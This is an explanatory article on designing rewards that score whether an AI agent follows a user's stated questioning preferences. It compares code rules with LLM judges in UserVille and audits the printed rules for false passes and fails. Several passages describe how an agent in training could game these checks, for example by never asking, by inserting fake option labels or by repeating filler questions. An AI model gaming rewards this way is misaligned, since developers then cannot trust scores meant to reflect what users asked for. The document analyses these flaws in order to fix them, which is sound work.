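# Rewards that check whether an AI agent follows a user's stated preference: rules, LLM judges and their reliability

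## What a preference-adherence reward measures

A preference-adherence reward is a score that developers use to train an AI agent. It measures whether the agent interacted with its user the way the user asked during one complete run of a task. The preference may concern how many questions the agent asks, when it asks them or what form they take, such as "ask me one thing at a time" or "ask only at the start". Developers compute the score automatically, with a few lines of code or with a language model that reads the record of the run, and add it to a separate score for completing the task. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes UserVille, a training environment with this kind of reward, and PPP (productive, proactive and personalized), a training method to go with it. The paper lists the criterion and penalty for all 20 of UserVille's preferences,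 so readers can inspect the whole reward.

### A fixed bug and a broken preference

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent that a time-series table in a Python library gives a misleading error when they remove a column. They don't mention a setting they changed beforehand, and they say they answer only multiple-choice questions. The agent reads the code and tries several times to reproduce the error, but fails. It then asks, "What exact steps lead to the error?" The programmer replies, "I don't know." The agent goes back to the code, finds the check that produces the message, and writes a patch that passes the project's tests.

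The bug comes from a session that Sun and colleagues published, in which the user did answer the agent's question. The wish for multiple-choice questions and the flat refusal both come from their list of preferences. A user with this preference gives that refusal to any question without options.

A reward for task success depends only on the patch. In this session the agent ignored the user's one request about how to interact with them, but the tests pass, so it earns the same reward as if it had offered options A, B and C and received a useful answer. Only a second reward, computed from the exchange with the user, can reflect the difference.

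Users often open with partial reports. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, draws on 13,530 code-changing sessions with a commercial assistant, and in about 53% of them the user opens with a clear symptom and no view of the cause. Agents seldom ask for the missing information. In the real coding sessions studied in *SWE-chat* (2026), agents sought clarification in roughly 3% of turns, while users pushed back against their output in nearly half. *SWE-Together* (2026) argues that an evaluation of coding agents has to cover the quality of the interaction and the user's effort as well as the final code. These figures suggest the setting is realistic, but they don't measure how often users state a preference about questions and then see an agent ignore it.

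### Sessions, rewards and simulated users

An agent, in the sense that matters here, is a language model connected to tools: it can open files, run a search or execute a program, read what comes back, and choose its next step. A session is the full record of one such run. Sun and colleagues write it as

τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T),

where each a is something the model produced (its reasoning and a tool call) and each o is what the tool returned. A reward is a function that takes the whole of τ and gives back a number. Asking the user is one more tool call in this scheme, named `ask_user`, and the user's reply is the observation that follows. This is convenient for anyone writing a check, because every question the agent asked sits in the record at a known place.

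Reinforcement learning uses these scores to change the model's behaviour. The training program has the current model attempt the same task several times (eight in the PPP runs) and scores each session. It then adjusts the model to make the steps in higher-scoring sessions more likely and those in lower-scoring sessions less likely. Suppose six of eight attempts fix the time-series bug, and two of those six ask their question as multiple choice. With a task reward alone, all six score the same, and training reinforces all of them, though most ask open questions. If the reward also includes a term for adherence, the two multiple-choice sessions score higher than the other four.

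Training of this kind needs many thousands of sessions, far too many for human volunteers, so researchers use a simulated user, which is a second language model instructed to play a person. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulated user as a function from the conversation so far to a probability distribution over what the user might say next. Its instructions include a goal that the agent cannot see and has to learn by asking.

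The developer then needs a way to check whether the agent followed the preference. For "ask no questions", this can be a rule, which is ordinary code that counts the calls to `ask_user` and returns a failure if there are any. "Ask only questions an amateur could answer" is harder to check with code, so the developer writes a criterion, called a rubric, and gives it to a judge, a language model that reads the question and decides whether it meets the criterion. In UserVille, the rubric for the multiple-choice user is a single sentence saying that a question passes if it provides options and fails otherwise.

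### How UserVille is built

UserVille starts from existing test collections whose task descriptions are complete enough to solve without asking questions. Studying an agent's questions requires missing information, so a language model first rewrites each description into a vaguer prompt that keeps the original intent but omits some information and blurs specific details. The agent receives the vague version, while the simulated user keeps the precise one and can answer from it. The rewriting may well remove more than a real bug report leaves out, since the typical opening in *UserSWE* at least includes a clear symptom.

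Each simulated user also has one preference from the pool of 20. Sun and colleagues train the agent on 12 preferences and hold out the other 8 to test whether it can follow preferences it wasn't trained on.

| Seen in training (12) | Held out for evaluation (8) |
|---|---|
| No specific preference | Question in Italian |
| Very short questions | At least five languages in one message |
| Detailed questions with context | English, all in capital letters |
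| At least three questions | No commas |
| Questions only at the beginning | Whole message in JSON, a data format |
| No questions | Includes a joke |
| Multiple choice only | Includes code or document snippets with references |
| Can answer expert questions | Exactly three sentences |
| Only simple, common-sense questions | |
| All questions in one turn | |
| One question at a time | |
| Agent tries first, asks only when blocked | |

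Most of the training preferences in the left column govern whether, when and how much to ask, or how hard the question may be. Nearly all the held-out preferences in the right column govern the wording or format of the message, and some are artificial, such as wanting five languages in one question. Good results on the held-out preferences would therefore show that the agent carries over a habit of following format instructions, but would be weaker evidence that it follows new preferences about when to ask. Two training preferences, "no specific preference" and "can answer expert questions", have no criterion attached.

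The agent under training is Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open-weight language model with 36 billion parameters, and GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. The agent trains on two types of task. In the software task, it reads a code repository and names the functions that need editing to resolve an issue. Full bug fixing, as in the time-series session, takes too much computation to train on, so Sun and colleagues use it only for evaluation. In the research task, which they call Deep-Research, the agent can search and open pages, and must find the answer to a hard question in a fixed set of documents. Each training task appears 13 times, once with a precise prompt and 12 times with a vague prompt and a preference.

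At the end of a session UserVille produces three scores.

- *Productivity* is task success. For the software task it is an F1 score, which balances how many of the named functions are right against how many of the right functions the agent named. The research task has one correct answer, and full bug fixing has unit tests.
- *Proactivity* is about the effort the agent demanded of the user. A question costs low effort if the precise prompt already contains the answer, medium effort if the user cannot or will not answer, and high effort if the user would have to go and find something out. The session takes the level of its most demanding question, and only a low-effort session counts as a success.
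- *Personalization* is preference adherence: 1 if the agent followed the preference, 0 if it did not.

Sun and colleagues average the last score only over sessions in which the agent asked at least one question. This makes sense for most preferences, since an agent that asks nothing can't ask badly. Taken literally, though, the definition excludes every session that respects the wishes of a user who wants no questions, so that user's average covers only violations.

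### Adherence beside success and effort

Sun and colleagues also ran several off-the-shelf models through UserVille and found that higher task success did not always come with better adherence. On the software task, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, scored 55.83 for productivity (task success) and 12.96 for personalization (adherence), while the older GPT-4.1 scored 25.08 and 53.04. This reversal indicates that adherence is not a by-product of competence. The comparison is rough, because each model's adherence score covers only the sessions in which that model asked questions. GPT-5's adherence also varied by task, reaching 71.36 on the research task.

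Newer coding agents still fail to keep following users' instructions, according to *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow a growing set of constraints over several turns. Compliance with constraints from the user's instructions decayed faster than compliance with constraints from the repository's policy files, and agents were worse at replacing an old constraint than at adding a new one. The constraints include things like file paths and text encoding, so this is only indirect evidence about how agents ask questions.

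Effort and adherence are easier to confuse because both come from the exchange with the user. They coincide in the time-series session, where the programmer's "I don't know" makes the open question a medium-effort one, so UserVille counts the same mistake under both proactivity and personalization. This happens only because this type of user refuses to answer. The two can differ when a user who wants one question at a time receives three easy ones in a single message. If the precise prompt contains all three answers, the effort is low, but the agent has still violated the preference.

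The two scores can also conflict. UserVille classes a session as high-effort when the agent received a vague prompt, asked nothing and got the answer wrong, because the user then has to check and correct the work. With the user who wants no questions, an agent may produce a high-effort session by following that preference. Adherence measures whether the agent followed the preference, which may be a bad one for the task.

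### Adherence beside general helpfulness

Adherence is relative to what the particular user said, so a single judgement of how pleasant or helpful the agent was cannot measure it. Users in the preference pool differ on whether questions should be very short or detailed, whether the agent should ask everything in one turn or one question per turn, and whether it should ask at least three questions or none. No single manner of asking satisfies all of them. A judge of general helpfulness could give the agent's open question about the time-series error a high mark, which it would deserve only with a different user.

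Earlier work on training with simulated users left this term out. Wu and colleagues rewarded task success, subtracted a penalty for conversation length, and added a language model's score for qualities such as engagement and interactivity. The eight environments in *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which range from guessing games to travel booking, reward progress towards completing the task.

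The travel environment in *UserRL* does involve preferences, but they are part of the task's content, because the agent has to find out what the traveller likes and recommend the right booking. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *topical* preferences, which concern what a user prioritizes or likes, such as a type of hotel, from *behavioural* preferences, which concern how the user communicates and reasons, including tone and style of interaction. UserVille's preferences are behavioural, whereas those in the travel environment are topical.

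### Stated and inferred preferences

Xu and colleagues also distinguish explicit preferences, which the user states directly, from implicit ones, which the agent must infer from behaviour or context. This distinction is independent of the first. For example, a user can state a taste in hotels, or reveal a dislike of long questions only by answering them curtly. An adherence reward, as defined here, covers explicit preferences.

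Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested language models on 1,300 preferences belonging to 100 invented users. The preferences were expressed in four ways: outright, in passing during a conversation about something else, through hints such as rhetorical questions, metaphors or emotion, and, in the hardest condition, through remarks scattered over several conversations. Performance dropped significantly as the expression became less explicit and as the conversation history grew longer. Only the first two ways count as stating a preference, because the user has put the wish into words, though the agent may have to remember it for a long time.

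When a user hasn't stated a preference, the agent has to infer it. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reports that GPT-5 variants are only 40–55% accurate at inferring implicit preferences from earlier conversations. *PB-GRPO* (2026) trains agents with simulated users who hide wishes, such as wanting a sympathetic listener instead of immediate advice, and a judge scores how well the dialogue satisfied them. A low score could mean that the agent missed the wish or that it noticed the wish but responded badly. To separate these cases, Guo and colleagues score awareness of the preference separately from alignment with it.

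When the user has said "multiple choice only", much of that ambiguity goes away, because the agent was told the preference and the developer could write the check before the session began. A verdict of "not followed" on the question about the time-series error then means that the agent did not follow an instruction it had received, provided that the rule or the judge assessed the session correctly.

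## Choosing a rule, a judge or both

Before choosing between a rule and a judge, a developer has to decide how a preference applies in unclear cases, because otherwise neither can apply it consistently. For example, "Keep your questions short" leaves unclear whether ten short questions in a row would satisfy the user and how to score an agent that asks none.

### Making a preference checkable

Four decisions turn a preference into something that a rule or a judge can check:

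- *What to inspect.* "Multiple choice only" applies to each question, whereas "ask everything in one turn" applies to the whole session.
- *What triggers the preference.* For most of UserVille's users, the trigger is the agent asking something. A wish for at least three questions applies from the start, whatever the agent does.
- *What counts as a pass.* "Short" might mean one sentence, or fewer than 20 words.
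- *What to record if the trigger never occurs.* The session can pass, fail or receive no verdict.

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of instructions from 50 real agent applications, first checks whether a constraint has been triggered and leaves it out of the score if not. Some triggers are in the input and others are in the model's own output, as in "if you use Markdown, follow these rules". Most of UserVille's preferences are triggered by the agent's output, so an agent in training can learn to avoid the trigger. For a preference about how to ask questions, if a session without questions counts as a pass, never asking is the safest way to get a perfect adherence score. If such a session is left unscored, the adherence reward gives the agent no reason to ask, so that reason has to come from the task reward.

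Models also misread triggers. Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed, removed the "if" part and reran the models. More than 30% of the failures came from misjudging whether the condition applied. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and were following the constraints, not judging them, but a judge that has to work out the trigger itself faces the same reading task. It is therefore safer to determine the trigger in code where possible. In UserVille this is easy for any preference triggered by a question, since code only has to look for a call to `ask_user`.

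### A worked case: "ask only when you face a real blocker"

One of UserVille's users wants the agent to try the task alone first and ask only when something really blocks it. Sun and colleagues give the judge a one-sentence criterion, which a question meets if it "shows prior effort and identifies a real blocker".

The developer should inspect each question together with the steps that led to it. The criterion covers only the question, so an agent could meet half of it by writing that it has already tried everything. The session record is better evidence of effort. In the time-series session, the agent spent more than a dozen turns exploring the code and failing to reproduce the error before asking anything. A program can confirm this by counting the tool calls before the first `ask_user`.

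Asking a question triggers the preference. It forbids questions when there is no blocker, but it doesn't require the agent to ask about every blocker. An agent that guesses at missing information may therefore ruin the task without violating the preference.

The pass condition is the hard part, because someone has to define a real blocker. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains coding and database tasks that agents can rarely finish without asking for help. Its blockers are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that meet seven criteria. Among other things, the agent must be unable to complete the task correctly without the information, and unable to find it by searching or guessing.

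By that standard, it is unclear whether the question about the time-series error should pass. The agent didn't know about a setting the user had changed, which looks like a blocker, but that information wasn't critical if the agent could find the faulty check in the code anyway. A judge that reads only the question can't tell whether the agent could have found it.

Trinh and colleagues decide which questions will get an answer before the session begins. Human annotators take a complete task, remove or obscure three to five pieces of information, and record each in a registry with a description, the answer, and examples of questions that would request it. A language model then compares each question the agent asks with the registry. If the question targets an entry, the agent receives the answer; otherwise it receives the fixed reply "irrelevant question". The model only has to match a question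 to a list, which is a much narrower job than judging whether the agent was stuck.

The matches give two measures. If Q is the set of questions the agent asked, Q_rel the questions that target a blocker, B the registered blockers and B_addr the blockers that the agent resolved by asking, then

precision = |Q_rel| / |Q|,  recall = |B_addr| / |B|.

Trinh and colleagues combine precision and recall into their main score, Ask-F1, the harmonic mean 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores only 14.5%. Precision is the relevant measure for the user's preference, and a strict check would require it to be 100%. Recall measures whether the agent asked when it needed to, which fits better with the reward for task success. Using Ask-F1 as an adherence reward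 would penalize an agent for failing to ask, although the user never requested that it ask.

If the agent asks nothing, precision is 0/0, which is undefined, so the developer has to decide whether the agent passes. Passing it is faithful to the user's words, since the agent never interrupted without cause. But if the task reward is weak, a pass would also teach the agent to guess instead of asking.

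Building a registry takes a lot of human work. The benchmark has 300 tasks with 1,131 blockers, and each task went through five or six rounds of human review. UserVille offers a starting point that takes less work, because a developer could list the details that are in the precise prompt but missing from the vague one. Not every missing detail is a blocker, though. The software prompts shrink from about 194 words to 11 on average, and much of the omitted text isn't needed to fix the bug.

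### How UserVille checks its 20 preferences

Sun and colleagues write in their main text that six of the 20 preferences use rules and 14 use a judge. Their appendix tables show four preferences with a rule, 14 with a judge, and two with no check. The two accounts agree if the six include the two unchecked preferences, which an agent cannot violate.

The last column of the table below gives an assessment of what code could decide, which is not part of UserVille.

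| Preference | UserVille's check | Could code decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| At least three questions | Rule | Already does |
| Questions only at the beginning | Rule | Already does |
| No questions | Rule | Already does |
| All questions in one turn | Rule | Already does |
| No specific preference | None | Nothing to check |
| Can answer expert questions | None | Nothing to check |
| Very short questions | Judge | Largely, with a sentence and word limit |
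| Detailed questions with context | Judge | No |
| Multiple choice only | Judge | Largely, by finding labelled options |
| Only simple, common-sense questions | Judge | No |
| One question at a time | Judge | Largely, by counting question marks |
| Tries first, asks only when blocked | Judge | The effort, but not the blocker |
| Question in Italian* | Judge | Largely, with a language identifier |
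| At least five languages* | Judge | Largely, but less reliably |
| English, all in capital letters* | Judge | Exactly, for the capitals |
| No commas* | Judge | Exactly |
| Whole message in JSON* | Judge | Exactly, with a parser |
| Includes a joke* | Judge | No |
| Snippets with references* | Judge | Largely, by matching against the files |
| Exactly three sentences* | Judge | Largely, with a sentence splitter |

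\* Held out for evaluation.

UserVille's four rules all check something about the whole session, such as how many times the agent asked or when, while its 14 judged criteria all check the content of a single message. It uses a judge for message content even where code could check it, probably for convenience, since the simulated user has to read each question anyway to answer it.

Code that can check several of the judged preferences has existed since 2023. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the benchmark that established code-checked instructions. Its 541 prompts are built from 25 kinds of instruction, each of which a simple program can check. These include avoiding commas, writing in English capitals, wrapping the output in JSON, using a given language and writing a given number of sentences. These five match five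 of UserVille's eight held-out preferences.

In UserVille, a language model judges all eight held-out preferences, even simple ones such as whether a message contains a comma. The evidence that the trained agent follows new preferences therefore depends entirely on that model's verdicts. A few lines of code run over the saved sessions would independently check the results for at least three of the eight.

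Even preferences that code can check exactly need a precise pass condition. A single sentence in double quotation marks is valid JSON, so a parser accepts it unless the developer requires an object with named fields. If a user asks for no commas, a simple search rejects a message that quotes the Python list `['time', 'flux']`, though the user may not mind that comma. A search for the English comma also misses the Chinese one. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark in Chinese and English for models that process images and text, notes that most code-checked benchmarks still centre on English, and uses separate rules for each language.

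Some approximate checks fail predictably. A sentence splitter may count the full stop in `table.py` as the end of a sentence, and a language identifier has little Italian text to go on when a short Italian question contains a long English error message. For snippets, code could even be stricter than the present judge, because the user wants at least three lines of quoted material and the judge's criterion omits the number.

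### Weighing code against a judge

*Computing time.* A rule takes negligible computing time, but a judge can take up most of a training run. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow written constraints, using QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, as the judge. On eight high-end graphics processors, it took about 180 seconds to score one batch, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. A smaller judge, trained to imitate QwQ-32B, took 120 seconds on a single processor. UserVille's judge should need less computing time per session, since it reads individual questions and the trained agent asks only about one per session on the software task.

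*Repeatability.* A rule always returns the same verdict on the same session, but a judge's verdict can change with the model behind it. Sun and colleagues tested one trained agent with five models as the simulated user, and its adherence score on the software task ranged from 83.25 with GPT-5 to 95.88 with GPT-4.1. Changing the model also changed the simulated user's replies, so the judge may not account for the whole difference. Trinh and colleagues chose an open-weight model with frozen weights for their matching step partly so that later researchers could reproduce the scores.

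Code cannot check many of the preferences users state. Peng and colleagues used code to check length, format and keyword constraints and a judge for everything else, such as style. About 78% of the constraints in their training data went to the judge. UserVille uses a judge for a similar share, 14 of its 18 checked preferences, but most of those 14 could move wholly or largely to code. How much a judge has to check depends on which preferences the developer chooses as well as on the nature of language.

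Rules often reject harmless variations. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text make an exact match fail. They therefore use a looser check that also tries the response with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, and with every combination of these edits. The response passes if any version passes. This removes some false fails but creates false passes, because a response over a word limit may meet it once a line is removed. An LLM judge handles such variations without a list of edits.

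In *VerIF*, Peng and colleagues combine rules and an LLM judge in one reward. Before training, a language model writes code to check each length, format or keyword constraint. During training, the judge assesses all the remaining constraints together. The code and the judge each return 0 or 1, and the reward is their average. In a preliminary test of choosing which of two responses followed an instruction better, the combination was correct 58% of the time, against 49% for code alone and 37% for the judge alone. Scores can fall below 50% presumably because rating both responses equally doesn't count as a correct choice.

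### Rule first, judge when the rule is inconclusive

*VerIF* decides which route a constraint takes from its type. A developer can also let the individual case decide. The Huawei Cloud team behind *SearchArt* (2026), a method for training web-search agents, scores final answers this way:

1. A program compares the agent's answer with the reference answer, for example by exact match, numerical consistency or equality of sets.
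2. If the program confirms a match, the reward is 1 and no judge is involved.
3. If the comparison is inconclusive, a judge reads the query, the answer and the reference, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Typical causes are a paraphrase, a second name for the same entity, or different formatting.

The team's rule can confirm an answer but never reject one, so wrong answers go to the judge along with correct answers that are worded differently. This is sensible for factual answers, where a failed text match is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, but it means every rejection depends on the judge.

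For preferences, a rule can sometimes establish failure as well. With m as the message and J as the judge, the adapted design is

V(m) = 1 if the rule establishes a pass, 0 if it establishes a failure, and J(m) otherwise.

For the Italian-speaking user, a language identifier could decide any long message in one language and send short or mixed ones to the judge. For the multiple-choice user, a rule could accept a question with options labelled A, B and C and send everything else to the judge. The judge is useful for questions like the one in the time-series session, where the agent asked for the sequence of operations that caused the error, including whether the user was trying to remove the time column or other columns. That question contains two unlabelled alternatives within a broader open question, so a search for "A)" can't determine whether it counts as multiple choice.

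The judge doesn't review cases the rule has settled, so it cannot correct the rule's mistakes. An agent could write "A) I ran the tests. B) I read the code. What causes the error?" and pass a rule that checks for option labels without offering any options. The rule should therefore settle only cases where it is almost certainly right. If the rule is always right, as when it checks for commas, a judge would add cost and a new source of error.

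### A verifier for each criterion

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write into the rubric whether a rule or a judge scores each criterion. They train models to answer questions about images, where some criteria concern a definite value and others concern meaning. Each criterion has a description, a weight, a reference and a label marking it as essential or additional. Some also have a tag naming the verifier that must score them, a small piece of code that compares texts, times, lists or other values. A judge scores each untagged criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

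Checking a tagged criterion takes two steps. First, a language model, the extractor, copies out the value given in the response, or returns an empty value if there is none. The verifier then compares that value with the correct one. The extractor never sees the correct value, because it might copy that instead of reading the response.

This arrangement has a loophole. A developer could have the extractor return "true" if the response correctly describes a man in a red hat standing to the left of a bicycle, then have code confirm that the value is "true". The check would look deterministic, but the language model would have made the whole decision. Yu and colleagues forbid this by requiring that code check a value taken from the response, never the extractor's judgement of the response.

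UserVille's harder formatting preferences fit this pattern well. For "exactly three sentences", the extractor should list the sentences and code should count them. Asking the extractor whether there are three would break the principle, and even mentioning the number might influence how it divides the text. For "one question at a time", the extractor should list each separate thing the agent wants to know. The time-series question has one question mark but asks for both the sequence of steps and the column, so a good extractor might return two items. Qi and colleagues use a similar hybrid to check the length of an abstract, with a language model finding the abstract and code counting its words.

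In one of Yu and colleagues' test cases, the separation prevented a false pass. The question was which component of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam, and the answer was "boiler". The response described a "main heat exchange vessel" at length without naming the component. The extractor found no answer, so the verifier returned 0, whereas a judge gave full credit because the description matched a boiler's function. In a larger audit with deliberately faulty responses, removing the verifiers raised false passes from 11.5% to 15.1% for responses without a final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for responses designed to fool the scorer. Removing them barely changed accuracy on ordinary responses.

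The gain is modest, and the extractor remains a weak point. With the verifiers in place, responses designed to fool the scorer still falsely passed 21.4% of the tagged criteria, compared with 13.7% of those that went to the judge. The two groups contain different criteria, so this doesn't show that judges are safer. A deterministic comparison offers little protection once the extractor has supplied the wrong value. UserVille's four existing rules avoid this problem because they read the session record directly.

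### A decision procedure

1. Write down what to inspect, the trigger, the pass condition and the verdict for a session in which the trigger never occurs.
2. Split a compound preference into parts. "Try first, then ask only about real blockers" has one part about effort and another about the content of the question.
3. If a program can decide every case of a part from the session record, use a rule alone.
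4. If a program could decide once someone had picked the relevant items out of the text, let a language model extract them without seeing the target, and let code count or compare them.
5. If a rule is reliable only in clear cases, let it decide those and send the rest to a judge.
6. For anything else, use a judge, and supply any facts that the message itself lacks, such as a list of the task's real blockers.

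## Writing rules that count questions, check their position or match text

Sun and colleagues write each of UserVille's four rules as a single line of Python that returns 0 if there is no violation and a negative number as the penalty if there is one.

| Preference | Rule as printed | In words |
|---|---|---|
| At least three questions (`answer_more`) | `min(1 * (stats['ask_turn'] - 3), 0)` | Subtract 3 from the number of ask turns, and return the result or 0, whichever is lower |
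| All questions in one turn (`ask_many`) | `- int(stats['ask_turn'] > 1)` | Return −1 if there was more than one ask turn |
| No questions (`no_ask`) | `- int(stats['ask_turn'] > 0)` | Return −1 if there was any ask turn |
| Questions only at the beginning (`only_begin`) | `- int('ask_question' in str(messages[3:]))` | Skip the first three messages, join the rest into one long text, and return −1 if "ask_question" occurs anywhere in it |

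An ask turn is one message in which the agent asks the user one or more questions. Three of the rules share the counter `ask_turn`. In the notes beside the rules, Sun and colleagues describe it as a count of questions for `answer_more` and a count of turns for `ask_many`, but neither meaning makes both rules correct. Suppose the agent asks three questions in one message. If the counter counts turns, it is 1, and `answer_more` penalizes the agent even though it asked three questions as requested. If it counts questions, it is 3, and `ask_many` penalizes the agent even though it put them all in one message as requested. The counter's name suggests that it counts turns, so the tests below use that meaning.

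The note for `answer_more` also describes a reward for more than three questions, but the formula has a maximum of 0, so a fourth question doesn't raise the score. A session without questions scores −3, three times the largest penalty from any of the other three rules.

### Running small sessions through the rules

The quickest way to find out what a rule actually checks is to write a few short sessions, decide by hand whether each one follows the preference, and compare your answers with the rule's. The table assumes that the record starts with a system message (the developer's standing instructions), the user's task and the agent's first message, and that the question tool appears as `ask_question`.

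| Session | Rule | Score | Verdict | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three questions in one message | `answer_more` | −2 | False fail | Counts turns instead of questions |
| Three turns, each asking only "OK?" | `answer_more` | 0 | False pass | Counts turns instead of questions |
| Three turns with one useful question each | `answer_more` | 0 | Correct | |
| One question in the whole session | `ask_many` | 0 | False pass | Checks half of the preference |
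| No questions | `ask_many` | 0 | False pass, if the user wants to be asked | Checks half of the preference |
| Three questions in one message, a fourth one later | `ask_many` | −1 | Correct | |
| No tool call, but the final answer ends with "Which version do you use?" | `no_ask` | 0 | False pass | Counts only calls to the tool |
| All questions in the first message; the agent later notes "no need for ask_question now" | `only_begin` | −1 | False fail | Matches text instead of events |
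| An extra set-up message comes before the task; the agent asks at once | `only_begin` | −1 | False fail | Depends on message order |
| One question, near the end | `only_begin` | −1 | Correct | |

The contrast between the first two rows is the most damaging. An agent that asks three sensible questions together loses two points, while one that interrupts the user three times with "OK?" loses none. Training on this rule alone would favour the interruptions.

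Whether a single question breaks `ask_many` depends on which of the paper's two wordings a developer follows. A single question satisfies the wording in the short list of preferences, "all questions in one turn", but not the full description, which says the user prefers several questions at once. The rule fits the short wording, and the paper's table of criteria labels the function `ask_one`. But a simulated user given the full description would still prefer several questions at once, which the rule doesn't check for.

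The `only_begin` rule has the most ways to go wrong because it searches everything after the third message, including the agent's private reasoning, the contents of files and the output of programs. If the programmer's project is a quiz game with a function called `ask_question`, an agent that asks all its questions at the start still fails if it later opens the file containing that function. Skipping the first three messages presumably excludes the system message, which probably describes the tool, and allows the agent to ask in its first message. But if the record labels each reply with the name of the tool that produced it, the reply to a permitted opening question is the fourth message and already contains the forbidden text, so every question would count as a violation.

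Sun and colleagues also use two names for the tool. Their formal description calls it `ask_user`, but the rule searches for "ask_question". If the running code used `ask_user`, the search would find no calls, and an agent could ask at any point and pass unless "ask_question" turned up by chance. If the code used `ask_question`, the rule would behave as in the table. The paper doesn't show which name the code used, so the mismatch isn't evidence of a bug. The code is public as *PPP-Agent*, and a developer who wants to reuse the rule should check the tool's name there first. A test session with one late question would also reveal the problem, since a rule with the wrong name would return 0.

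A rule makes the same mistake every time it scores the same session, so its mistakes matter more in training than their number might suggest. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to trigger a systematic false pass if it produces the trigger often enough to be rewarded for it. Agents ordinarily ask single questions, so a model in training will trigger the false pass in `ask_many` without having to search for it.

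### Reading tool calls instead of text

Most of these defects disappear if the rule reads a structured record, in which each tool call is an entry with named fields, instead of a counter or a block of text. Sample code from the software company Vercel gives its question tool separate fields for the question and the answer options. For counting, the useful change is to make the tool take a list of questions, one per entry. The four rules then become:

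```
calls     = all calls to ASK_TOOL, in order
turns     = the messages that contain those calls
questions = distinct, non-blank entries in the calls' question lists

answer_more:  PASS if count(questions) >= 3, else FAIL

ask_many:     NO VERDICT if count(turns) == 0
              PASS if count(turns) == 1 and count(questions) >= 2
              else FAIL

no_ask:       PASS if count(turns) == 0, else FAIL

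only_begin:   NO VERDICT if count(turns) == 0
              PASS if every turn comes before the first call
                   to any other tool
              else FAIL
```

`ASK_TOOL` should be the same constant that the program uses to register the tool with the agent, so that renaming the tool also updates the rule.

The new `only_begin` lets the agent ask questions until it starts work. Extra set-up messages and files that mention the tool no longer affect the result. The new rule also allows a follow-up question, which the printed rule forbids, because a second ask turn directly after the first still comes before any work. However, an agent fails if it looks at the project's list of files before asking, even if that leads to a better question. A developer who finds that too harsh could allow a fixed number of read-only calls first, as long as the instructions to the simulated user set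 the same limit.

Counting list entries also gives the wrong number when an agent puts three questions into one entry or asks two things with one question mark, as in the time-series session. The tool can refuse an entry with more than one question mark and tell the agent to split it, but this fixes only the first case. Removing blanks and repeats stops an agent from sending "OK?" three times, but "OK?", "Ready?" and "Shall I go on?" still count as three questions. A developer who wants to catch worthless questions like these needs a judge to assess their content.

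The `no_ask` rule still doesn't check the final answer for questions. Searching that answer for question marks would flag "Which version do you use?", but it would also flag the harmless "Why did this fail? The cause was a changed setting." Here too, the designer can either accept a known false pass or send the doubtful cases to a judge.

Separate fields also make "multiple choice only" easier to check. With Vercel's design, the rule can require at least two different, non-blank options in every call instead of searching the wording for "A)" and "B)".

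### Checking format with code

Some evidence suggests that moving some of UserVille's format preferences from the judge to code would be worthwhile. Peng and colleagues repeated their *VerIF* training with parts of the reward removed. With both code and judge, the trained model scored 84.5 on IFEval, the benchmark of code-checkable instructions. Two variants without the code checks scored 76.2 and 81.7, and one without the judge scored 74.7. On CFBench, another test of instruction following, removing the code checks made little difference: the variants without them scored 70 and 73, compared with 72 for the full reward. Code checks therefore helped most when the final test also consisted of code checks, as it would for a developer who wants to enforce formats.

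A language model can help write the checks. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model read each prompt before training and extract its explicit constraints, such as length limits, counts and forbidden strings, into a restricted structured form. The system compiles these into code, uses the same code to score every response to that prompt, and leaves requirements about meaning to a judge. Building the check before any response exists keeps it from being tailored to a particular answer, but the check can still be wrong from the start. Gupta and Joshi report a case from software testing in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the known correct solution. Any generated check should at least have to accept a message that a person has marked as correct.

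Many systems store a tool call's arguments as JSON, so even a plain question may appear in the record as `{"question": "Which version?"}`. A rule that checked the whole call would classify every question as JSON. It should check only the value of the question field, which is what the user reads.

**JSON.** UserVille's short description asks for a message "wrapped entirely as valid JSON (no extra text)". A reasonable check is:

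```
value = parse(message)       # the whole message; repeated keys are errors
PASS if value is an object
     and at least one field contains non-blank text
else FAIL
```

Parsing the whole message catches extra text that a search for a pair of braces would miss, such as "Here is my question:" before the object. Repeated keys need a separate check, because Python's standard parser accepts `{"question": "Which version?", "question": ""}` and keeps only the last value, which is empty. It is harder to decide whether to reject a Markdown code fence, the three backticks that language models often add before and after the object. The fence violates "no extra text" and would break a program that parsed the message, but a user in a chat window would never see the backticks.

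**Commas.** The developer has to decide whether to search quoted code for commas. If code is removed first, an agent can quote `remove(a, b)` without failing, but it could also put its whole question in code formatting and use commas freely. The wording in UserVille's short description is no commas "anywhere", which favours searching everything. The agent can then usually comply by naming the function without its arguments. A number such as 10,000 also fails, but the agent can write 10000 instead.

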